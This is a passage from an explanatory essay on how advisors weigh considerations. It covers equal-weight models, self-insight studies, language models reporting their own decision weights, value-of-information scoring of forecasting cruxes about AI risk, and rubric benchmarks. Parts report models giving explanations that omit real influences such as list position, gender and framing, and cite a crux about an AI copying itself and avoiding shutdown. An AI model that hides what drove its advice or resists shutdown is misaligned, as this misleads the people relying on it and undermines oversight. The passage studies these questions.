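| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The formulas inferred from the judges' choices beat the judges every time, but this doesn't show that the formulas contain the judges' expertise without the inconsistency. Random weights did about as well as those formulas or better, and equal weights beat both, so whatever the judges knew about the relative importance of the cues was less useful than treating all cues alike.

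Different weights often put cases in nearly the same order. Suppose one advisor counts access to jobs (*X*) twice as much as cleaner air (*Y*), and another does the reverse. If the two benefits vary equally across cities and are uncorrelated, the advisors' totals, 2*X* + *Y* and *X* + 2*Y*, have a correlation of (2 + 2)/5, or 0.8. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" for the fact that accuracy changes very little near the best weights.

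This is a serious objection to testing how well an advisor weighs considerations. If an advisor has found the right considerations and knows whether each is a pro or a con, it may only need to count each side. Coverage, which has looked like a poor measure so far, would then capture most of what matters.

Dawes argued that experts excel at choosing the cues and knowing whether each should raise or lower the prediction. His random weights worked only because people who understood the problem had already chosen the cues. In a study he cites, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated each case's overall severity. These ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. This fits Shanteau's view that experts stand out by knowing what is relevant.

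Dawes also described a 1974 dispute in Denver, where police wanted a new hollow-point bullet and opponents said it would cause terrible injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should accomplish. They said it should stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and avoid harming bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated bullets on each of these three criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the criteria, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that was better at stopping attackers than the existing one and less likely to injure people. The city council accepted it.

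Equal weights led to that choice, but the weights mattered less than the earlier step of separating what a bullet does from what the city wanted. According to Dawes, all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight.

### When equal weights fail

Equal weights do badly when options that are good in one way tend to be bad in another. If the correlation between job access and clean air is ρ instead of zero, the correlation between the two advisors' totals becomes (4 + 5ρ)/(5 + 4ρ). With ρ at +0.5 it is 0.93, so the advisors nearly always agree. With ρ at −0.5 it is only 0.5, and with ρ at −0.8 it is zero. Dawes noted that the flat maximum seems to hold only if the cues are not negatively correlated. Cues are often negatively correlated in policy debates, because people rarely spend long discussing an option that is worse in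 every way.

Fitted weights also have an advantage when there are many cases per cue. Dawes put the requirement at 15 or 20. The psychiatric problem in the table had 861 patients and 11 cues, or about 78 patients per cue, and the fitted weights clearly did better. Equal weights can also dilute a cue that is much better than the rest. In a study of bankruptcy, loan officers who saw five financial ratios classified 74% of companies correctly, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly.

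His evidence is also about ranking many cases, whereas a council has to make one decision. In the original free-bus example, counting three pros against two cons happens to give the right answer. If the lost fares had a weight of −7 instead of −5, the council should reject the plan, but the count would still favor it. Heuer's table of hypotheses had the same weakness, because three trivial facts together counted for more than the stocks of blood.

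A tester can use Dawes's objection to check the test by scoring an imaginary advisor that gives every consideration equal weight. If that advisor does nearly as well as the best possible one, the test measures whether advisors can find considerations and tell whether each counts for or against an option. To measure weighing, the tester needs more cases in which equal weights give the wrong answer.

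### Do people know their own weights?

In 1954 a student of Hammond's compared the weights clinicians said they used to estimate patients' intelligence with the weights implied by their estimates, and found that the clinicians couldn't describe their weights accurately. Later researchers often found the same.

Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty suspected that the problem was asking people to state their weights as numbers. They instead showed each person several sets of weights, including one derived from that person's own judgments, and asked them to pick it out, a method used in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992). Most people were quite successful, according to Dhami and Mumpower. But recognizing weights is easier than stating them, since someone who knows only that they care unusually much about price might find their own weights from that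 clue alone.

A mismatch between stated and captured weights can also come from the measurements. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such studies compare two estimates, one from a regression and one from the judge's own description, and either can be wrong. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which examines how people rate AI answers, lists two possibilities besides poor self-knowledge: the researchers may measure a feature differently from how people perceive it, and people's weights may change with the request.

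Studies with better measurement have found that people report their weights more accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between two homes or two movies that differed on nine attributes, then reported their weights. The average correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82.

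Earlier researchers had used regressions that assumed everyone adds up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people did, while the rest used shortcuts, so the earlier researchers may have faulted people for failing to describe weights they never used. Other participants, who watched someone's choices and were offered money for guessing that person's weights, were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. This suggests that people know something about their reasons beyond what they could infer from watching their own choices. But the people who made the choices had just made 100 similar ones based on their own tastes, which are much easier to describe than the reasons for one complicated recommendation.

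### Asking language models about their weights

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters with random preferences, using 50 examples per character. Before asking the models about those preferences, the researchers had to check that the models had learned them, so they had each model make 50 new choices for each character. The weights inferred from those choices correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 and 0.87.

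The researchers asked the models to report their weights in separate conversations, so a model couldn't infer the answer from its choices. These reports produced the correlations of about 0.5 mentioned earlier. Copies without the training gave reports that were almost unrelated to those weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people like in a condo can't explain the result.

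The researchers then trained the models further by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting preferences that nobody had trained into them. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose in a certain way might also teach a model to describe itself that way. Both models are now old, and the training covered only choices between options with five attributes.

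Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested newer small models without training any preferences into them. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. For policies, the attributes were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. Every pair involved a trade-off. A formula fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted about 80% of its new ones. But the attribute the formula identified as decisive matched the one the model named only 61% of the time (70% for policies).

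Some of that 39% may reflect errors in the formula rather than misreported reasons, because the formula is an estimate and failed to predict a fifth of the choices. A small error in the weights can change which attribute ranks first when two contribute almost equally. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, an obviously irrelevant attribute, the models hardly ever named symmetry as the main reason.

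Some influences on a model's choices almost never appear in its explanations. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) examined 21,143 reasons that models gave for recommending physicians. The models often mentioned patient ratings and price, roughly in line with how much these affected the choice. A doctor's position in the list accounted for about 8% of the total influence on the choice, but at most 4% of the reasons mentioned it. Gender and ethnicity accounted for 3.0% and 3.5% of the influence, and no more than 0.03% of the reasons mentioned either. Patients would probably want to know about these influences, though a short explanation can't list every minor one.

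Explanations can also omit larger influences. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), changing how a report was framed reversed between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions, depending on the model. The models acknowledged the framing in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. They named changes to numbers more easily, so some of the omissions may occur because changes to prose are harder to describe. Either way, people reading the advice aren't told about something that could have reversed the decision.

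### Telling a model which weights to use

An organization that knows its priorities could state them to its AI advisor. Weller and Barkett (2026) tested this in *Whose Alignment?* with 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They inferred the weights of the court and of ten models, then compared each model's weights with the court's on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Without guidance, the models scored from −0.21 (GPT-5.4-nano) to 0.84 (GPT-5.4-mini). When the researchers told the models which features the court treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators, GPT-5.4-nano's score rose by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. Models that already resembled the court changed little.

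The same approach mostly failed on old German credit decisions. Half of the test cases were good risks, but DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. Both were close to chance, with accuracies of 52.5% and 48.3%. Describing the bank's weights to the models barely brought their own weights closer to the bank's. The bank had given considerable weight to sex and to whether the applicant was a foreign worker. The models gave these factors less, so a low score for matching the bank may partly reflect well on a model.

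Both cases treat weights as one thing, but a decision under uncertainty combines an estimate of what is true with a view of which mistake would be worse. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated the two using written descriptions of patients who might need emergency care. They asked a model in one conversation for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in another whether to send the patient to an emergency department.

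Suppose missing an emergency is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If the probability of an emergency is *p*, then, counting an unnecessary visit as one unit of harm, the expected harm is *pk* for keeping the patient at home and 1 − *p* for sending them in. A consistent advisor should send the patient in when *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*), which is about 9% if *k* is 10 and 50% if *k* is 1. Two advisors who both put the probability at 30% could therefore give opposite advice because they weigh the two errors differently. The researchers worked backwards from each model's decisions and its own probabilities to find the *k* that best explained those decisions.

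The highlighted models were very good at ranking patients. Given a random emergency and a random other case, their estimates would rank the emergency higher 95% to 99% of the time. But the priorities implied by their decisions ranged from moderately to strongly favoring safety, and changed with how much reasoning a model did before answering. A hospital that switched models, or only changed a setting, could get a different policy on false alarms without anyone choosing it.

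The researchers then stated the priority in plain language, with values of *k* from 1/100 to 100. GPT-5.4 followed these closely over most of the range, as did the DeepSeek models when they reasoned first. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their choices in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their choices when they answered without reasoning. Some departure from the stated *k* at the extremes might be sensible, since a *k* of 100 means sending anyone with more than a 1% chance of an emergency. But a hospital that had chosen its ratio carefully would still get advice that reflects a different one.

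An advisor's priorities don't fully explain its choices. The experiment started from ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48% of the emergencies in these cases while unnecessarily sending about 10% of the other patients to emergency care. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this to an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary visits. However, they also found that the service caught fewer emergencies than it could have at the same false-alarm rate using the probabilities from GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly used. No single value of *k* can account for that gap. The evidence on emergencies is also limited, because the 64 emergencies in the main analysis were 16 variations each of only four cases.

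The inferred priorities also depend on accurate probabilities, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that they didn't match how often emergencies occurred. Suppose a model sends patients for emergency care whenever it puts the probability of an emergency at 30% or more, which implies a *k* of about 2.3. If only 10% of the patients it rates at 30% are real emergencies, it is acting like a well-informed doctor with a *k* of 9, so its policy is much more cautious in practice than its own probabilities imply.

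## Measuring how much a question matters by how far its answer would move a forecast

A forecast, such as a model's estimate that a patient needs emergency care, also depends on some considerations more than others. A tester can turn each consideration into a question that nobody can answer yet and ask how far the answer would move the forecast. The size of that change is the question's value of information, which was the reason for studying the air instead of the fares in the free-bus example.

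Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a recession next year at 10%. Question A is whether business investment will fall this quarter. The analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that it will, and would raise the recession forecast to 24% if investment fell and lower it to 4% if it didn't. On average, the answer would move the forecast by 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 6 = 8.4 percentage points.

Question B is whether a big bank will collapse this quarter. The analyst gives that only a 2% chance, but would raise the forecast to 50% if it happened. If it didn't, the forecast would fall to about 9.2%. The expected shift is 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 0.8, or about 1.6 points. Question A matters about five times as much, even though a bank collapse is much more dramatic than a fall in investment.

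The analyst can't choose the 9.2% freely, because the forecasts after a yes and after a no, weighted by the probability of each answer, have to average to today's 10%. If the analyst expects either answer to raise the forecast, today's forecast should already be higher.

### A formula for importance

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, measures movement differently. In the method that McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe, the shift from a forecast *p* to a new forecast *x* is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

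*D*(*x*, *p*) = *x* log₂(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) log₂((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*))

If *q* is the chance of a yes, and the forecast becomes *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no, then

value of information = *q* × *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *q*) × *D*(*p*₀, *p*)

On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about 20 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, which makes sense if doubling a small risk matters more. The institute then divides a question's score by the highest possible score for that forecaster, which is the score for learning whether the event will happen. For a 10% forecast, the maximum is 0.469 bits, so Question A's score of 0.061 bits is 13% of the maximum.

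| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Expected shift | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 24% | 4% | 8.4 points | 13% |
| B | 2% | 50% | 9.2% | 1.6 points | 3.3% |
| C | 50% | 13% | 7% | 3.0 points | 1.6% |

Question A comes first on both measures, but B and C swap places. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CruxBench* that such measures can rank the same questions differently. The institute's formula gives extra weight to large shifts in the forecast, so a small chance of a large shift can score higher than an even chance of a modest one. Neither ranking is wrong, but a tester has to choose a measure before marking an advisor's ranking.

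### Asking experts what would change their minds

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues used the formula to look for early signs that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

Each interviewee estimated that probability, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise the estimate a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, said what the estimate would become if it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The result is a *conditional tree*, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of what follows. The interviews took about an hour, and the researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions.

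Despite the 10% floor, interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, much like the one in Question B. A team of writers turned these ideas into 75 precise questions and sometimes loosened the terms to make a yes more likely.

Eight superforecasters then gave quick judgments on these questions, at about a minute each, and spent about 20 minutes each on a smaller set. The researchers obtained scores for 13 interview questions and for 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The highest score, 6.3% of the maximum, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths and the world responding ineffectively. The highest-scoring platform question,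 about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%.

The comparison favors the interviews, though. The researchers picked most of the 13 because they had done well in the one-minute round, and the same superforecasters gave the final scores. They picked the platform questions for their popularity, and people may follow a question because it is fun. Two interview questions that the researchers drew at random from the low scorers ended up at 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the popular ones. The researchers had collected 265 platform questions, and it would have been a fairer test to put all of them through the one-minute round too. (That round was not a reliable filter either. It had eliminated the question that eventually came first.)

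The scores also depended heavily on who gave them. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated some of the same questions, and they gave their highest score, 14.7%, to whether the world would still lack a safe, human-level AI in 2070. The superforecasters, who had started from a much lower estimate of the danger, gave that question 0.37%. Few people answered each question, so some of these differences may be noise. But the formula uses each person's own beliefs, so two people can correctly calculate very different values for the same question. An answer key for testing an advisor would have to specify whose forecast each question's answer is supposed to move.

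### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to look for questions that explained their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31.

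At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Several of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4, not to the arguments they had heard. The small shifts were unsurprising given the institute's earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion hardly moved either side (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

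The participants looked for *cruxes*, or questions whose answers would change their minds, and focused mostly on those that would resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux on how much its answer was expected to narrow the gap between a concerned participant and a sceptic. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

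The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a good reason not to expect much more than this, even if it looks like a failure. If a single question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

A question can be expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. Suppose a concerned forecaster is at 20% and a sceptic is at 1%, and both give a particular test result a 30% chance. Each person's possible future forecasts, weighted by their probability, must average to the present one, so the expected gap after the test is still 19 points. It is larger if one of the results would put the sceptic's forecast above the concerned forecaster's.

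For example, suppose the concerned forecaster gives the result a 60% chance and would move to 28% if it came and 8% if it didn't. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance and would move to 5% if it came and 0.6% if it didn't. The gap between them would be 23 points if the result came and about 7 if it didn't. If we put the chance of the result at 30%, between their two estimates, the expected gap is about 12 points, well below the current 19.

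In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI while disagreeing about extinction. If the two sides in the collaboration had similar expectations for 2030, no question about 2030 was likely to bring them much closer. The 5% is therefore better evidence of where they disagree than of how well they chose their questions.

Much of the disagreement seems to concern the more distant future. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (88% and 90%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups also differed about how fast the world usually changes and how much to trust an argument with many steps.

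A question can matter a great deal to each side even if its answer would not narrow the gap between them. At least half the participants in each group had a crux worth 5% to 10% or more of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant at 25%, who would move to 6.2% on a yes and 29.7% on a no, and a sceptic at 1%, who would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. If each crux has a 20% chance of a yes, the expected shifts are 7.5 points and about 1 point. The sceptic's crux is still worth a larger share of its maximum, about 9% compared with 5%, because a forecast of 1% has less uncertainty to remove.

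One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Such a change is worth attention because peers may well have learned something, but it isn't a reason why AI would or wouldn't be dangerous. A question can have just as high a value of information when its answer only indicates the level of risk as when it explains the risk, so an advisor could score well by naming questions that explain nothing.

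### Questions written by language models

Dai and colleagues replaced people's estimates with market prices. Their benchmark, CruxBench, uses 293 questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Eight language models each read up to ten news articles about a question and wrote one crux that should resolve within a given 30-day window. Another model later looked up when the crux resolved and its answer. The score is the divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and the average in the 24 hours after. A crux too vague to resolve scores zero.

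| Source of the crux | Average score (bits) | Equivalent move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | to about 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | to about 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | to about 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | to about 56% |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 | to about 55% |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | to about 71% |

Only the top three models scored significantly better than a random moment. The models were much closer to chance than to the hindsight score, though that score is not a realistic target because nobody can predict every surprise. Scores rose with general ability (a correlation of 0.90 across the eight models), and developers have released stronger models since, so current ones would probably do better.

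These are averages because a single crux's score means little. A market shows what happened after only one of the two answers. Question B has a value of 0.015 bits, but it would score 0.74 bits if the bank collapsed and almost nothing if it didn't, so a tester who scored it once would nearly always call it worthless.

The score also depends on when a question is resolved. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders bet on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 found essentially the same consideration, but Claude asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002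 bits.

Dai and colleagues also checked the cruxes against the actual outcomes, a closer test than the market scores of whether they were good reasons. They gave three other models each crux with its answer and asked for a forecast of the original question. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from all eight models reduced the error, even those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some of the benefit may come simply from having later information. The differences between models are more informative, and cruxes from models with higher market scores tended to help more. GPT-5.4 was an exception, coming third on market scores although its cruxes helped only a little, apparently because many of them concerned announcements and statements of intent, which can move traders without being strong evidence.

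Whether a reason helps other forecasters is a better test of it than the accuracy of the forecaster who gave it. Accurate forecasts can rest on poor reasons. Tetlock's simple statistical rules, for example, beat the experts without any understanding of politics. If a reason helps forecasters who didn't think of it, its success is harder to attribute to its author's luck.

### Do models know what their own forecasts depend on?

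A model might also name questions that sound important but have little to do with how it forecasts. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 59 college basketball games. GPT-5.4-nano read scouting reports on both teams and listed the uncertain facts it expected to decide its prediction. It then forecast each game nine times, and the researchers compared pairs of forecasts to find the facts on which the two disagreed.

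The researchers combined the two lists and grouped items that meant the same thing. Only 13.4% of the groups contained items from both lists, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels showing which list each item came from. For Iowa State against Kentucky, the model had named free throws in advance, but its forecasts differed over facts such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. The gap was similar on 15 questions from Metaculus, and three other model families also fell short.

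The result is less damning than it sounds when Reber and colleagues describe it as worse than a random shuffle. The shuffled figure is the overlap expected if both lists were random draws from the same pool, so lists about different things will overlap less than that. The instructions could account for some of the difference. The model had to name facts that would change the predicted winner, whereas the comparison included factual disagreements that fed into the forecasts, however small their effect, and counted them all equally without calculating their value of information. The number of turnovers in one past game may have been too minor to belong on the first list.

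The method can also miss the consideration that matters most. If all nine of the model's forecasts assume that a star player is fit, his fitness won't appear as a crux, even though news of an injury might reverse all of them.

### Guessing how one would react

Outside the markets, the inputs to these calculations are themselves judgments, so the formula gives how far an answer would move a particular forecast, which may differ from how far it should. For example, an analyst who believes that hemlines predict recessions would calculate a high value for a question about next season's hemlines.

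People also find conditional forecasts hard. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often gave incoherent answers at first. For example, someone might give a recession a 10% chance, a fall in investment a 30% chance, and a recession a 50% chance if investment falls. The last two figures imply at least a 15% chance of a recession, which contradicts the first. The researchers' survey software detected such answers and prompted forecasters to revise them, but coherent forecasts can still be wrong.

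The institute could find out in the 2030s whether its forecasters react to the answers as they predicted. The final question will take longer to answer. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of the institute's most informative questions, closes in July 2100. Most research on the accuracy of human forecasts covers periods of two years or less, so we know little about how accurate such distant forecasts are.

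With a language model, the tester doesn't have to wait to see whether investment falls. The tester could ask the model what its forecast would be if investment fell, then start a separate conversation, supply a realistic report that investment had fallen, and ask for a forecast. If the model said its forecast would be 24% but gives only 12% after reading the report, it has overstated how far the answer would move its forecast. This checks only whether the model can predict its own reactions, so a model that firmly believes hemlines are a useful predictor could pass.

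A more basic objection is that a single probability can hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes a die with a star on one face and three hidden faces that might also have stars. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance dominates AI risk and that methods that report a range suit it better. Revealing a hidden face would then be valuable because it would narrow the range, even if the analyst's best guess stayed the same.

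### Moving a forecast without changing a decision

The answer to a question can move a forecast a long way without changing what anyone should do. Suppose a company could take a precaution that costs 30 units and would save it 100 if there is a recession. The precaution is worth taking only if the chance of a recession is above 30%, so at 10% the company should not take it. Question A's answers would move the chance to 24% or 4%, both below 30%, so the question is worth nothing for this decision. Question B matters because a bank collapse would raise the chance to 50%, where the precaution is worth 50 − 30 = 20 units on average. A collapse has a 2% chance, so the answer to Question B is worth 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 units.

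Question B, the more dramatic one, now matters more. But if the precaution cost 20 units instead of 30, Question A would be worth 0.3 × (24 − 20) = 1.2 units and Question B only 0.02 × (50 − 20) = 0.6. So an advisor can't say which question is most worth investigating without knowing what the client might do with the answer. CruxBench and the institute's formula both leave this out.

They also leave out disagreements about values. Two members of the bus council might agree on how many people would ride and how much revenue the city would lose, yet vote differently because one cares more about access to jobs. No future event will show which of them is right, so a search for cruxes would find none.

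People who disagree enormously about a forecast can also largely agree about what to do. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

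## Rubrics with weighted criteria: HealthBench, PRBench and MoReBench

Most requests for advice don't call for a forecast that could be checked against later events, so AI researchers often score the answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each carry points. Experts write a separate rubric for every task and assign negative points to criteria that describe faults. An *autograder*, a language model used in place of a human marker, then checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

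HealthBench and PRBench, two of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, turn those decisions into a score with the same formula:

score = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ (positive *wᵢ*)

Here *wᵢ* is the number of points for a criterion, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator sums only the positive points, so it is the most an answer can earn. The benchmark averages the scores over all its tasks and reports a negative average as zero.

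Suppose a rubric for the free-bus question has one decisive criterion, worth 10 points, for explaining that the plan fails unless it helps residents without cars reach jobs. It also has ten minor criteria, worth 3 points each, for mentioning things like visitors and drivers' hours. An answer that meets all the minor criteria but misses the decisive one scores 30 out of 40 (75%), while an answer that meets the decisive criterion and two minor ones scores 16 (40%).

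A real rubric can have the same weakness. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a question about how a bank can keep its liquid assets above the legal minimum in a crisis. It has 17 criteria worth 124 points. Four are worth 10 points each, including one for giving at least three numerical warning signs. An answer that missed all four but met every other criterion would score 84/124, or 68%, even though PRBench reserves 8 to 10 points for criteria an adequate answer must meet. The formula doesn't make such an answer fail, though in practice an answer that misses the central points will probably miss others too.

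### The three benchmarks

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, covers conversations about health. PRBench covers law and finance, with questions such as how to defend a man charged with wiretapping after he filmed a police officer. MoReBench (2025) covers moral dilemmas. In one, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to continue when the strongest climber shows signs of altitude sickness.

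| | HealthBench | PRBench | MoReBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 | 23,018 |
| Who wrote them | 262 physicians | 182 legal and financial professionals | 53 experts in moral philosophy |
| Points per criterion | −10 to +10 | −10 to +10 | −3 to +3 |
| Autograder | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | GPT-oss-120b |

MoReBench uses a slightly different formula, which also gives credit for avoiding faults. An answer that commits every fault and does nothing right gets 0, and one that does everything right and commits no faults gets 100.

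The autograders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. A common measure of agreement is *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal importance to agreement on criteria an answer meets and on those it doesn't. On PRBench, o4-mini's agreement with two experts averaged 0.80, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.81. The PRBench paper notes that its figures are higher than those reported for HealthBench. On MoReBench, GPT-oss-120b scored 0.77 against an expert's marks, compared with 0.75 for a second expert.

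These figures measure the reliability of yes-or-no marks, not whether the criteria carry the right number of points. In another check on PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria. But they judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, so they could have accepted all 17 criteria in the bank rubric while disagreeing about which four deserved 10 points.

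Models still have room to improve on all three benchmarks. In a late 2026 version of Scale AI's leaderboard for PRBench's legal tasks, Muse Spark 1.3 came first with 61.2%. The best finance score in the 2025 paper was 51%. For HealthBench, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2% on a subset of 1,000 hard conversations and 59.1% on HealthBench Professional, a later version. Those scores are adjusted for length and the model ran without extended reasoning, so they are probably not the highest possible. On MoReBench, Qwen3-235B had the best score for final answers in 2025, at 77.6%.

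Some newer models scored below older ones on the legal leaderboard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1%, below the 49.0% of GPT-5, a much older OpenAI model. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored 49.0%, almost ten points below Claude Fable 5.1, although the two ran at different reasoning settings. The newer models probably did not get worse at law. A change in the length or style of their answers could lower a rubric score without any loss of legal judgment.

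### The author's weights and the answer's weights

As with the standards for intelligence reports, a criterion's points show how much it matters to the grader, not how much weight the answer gives a consideration. If the decisive criterion in the bus rubric only requires the answer to mention access to jobs, a remark in the closing line earns the same 10 points as an argument that makes access to jobs the deciding factor.

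A model can also cover a point without getting it right. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) compared models' reports with expert-written references, item by item. The models wrote something on more than 67% of the required items, but the best model's F1 was only 26.8%. F1 combines how much of the expert's content the model included with how much of the model's content the expert's version supported. Those models are old now, so the size of the gap may have changed.

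Of the three benchmarks, MoReBench comes closest to testing how an answer weighs considerations. About a quarter of its criteria are in a category called Logical Process. According to its instructions to the experts, a good answer "assigns weights/importance/priority rules to the moral considerations" and justifies how they interact.

The rubric for the Himalayan dilemma shows how far the criteria follow those instructions. One criterion, worth 3 points, requires an answer that "Weighs at least two competing value propositions", such as research success and a colleague's well-being. Another, also worth 3, concerns how the conclusion "is justified by the reasoning presented in the analysis". A third, worth 2, checks whether the conclusion fits the values the answer has highlighted. All three test weighing, but MoReBench puts none of them in its Logical Process category. The seven criteria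 in that category mostly check whether an answer mentions something, such as the risk to grant funding or the extra work of caring for Alex.

Suppose an answer mentions every consideration in this rubric and states a conclusion, but never compares the considerations or explains how they support the conclusion. It would lose the 8 points for the three weighing criteria and earn the other 37 of the 45 positive points, or 82%. MoReBench's own formula also gives credit for avoiding two faults, which raises the score to 84%. Another answer could weigh the considerations explicitly and conclude that the team should push on because the grant matters more than Alex's life. It could get full marks, because the rubric has no criterion for which value should take priority.

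MoReBench's rubrics are designed not to favor a particular conclusion. Reviewers were told to remove criteria that assumed controversial moral claims. To check the rubrics for bias, the researchers had experts write high-quality arguments on opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 53% and 55% on the rubrics, with no significant difference. This is fair when both conclusions are defensible, but it means the benchmark can test whether an answer weighs considerations without testing whether it gives them the right weights.

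The researchers published scores for each category separately. In final answers, the 14 models satisfied the following shares of the criteria on average.

| Category | What it covers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Finding the relevant considerations | 68.9% |
| Clear Process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 72.1% |
| Logical Process | Integrating the considerations | 64.9% |
| Helpful Outcome | Clarifying the options and their implications | 73.0% |
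| Harmless Outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 85.1% |

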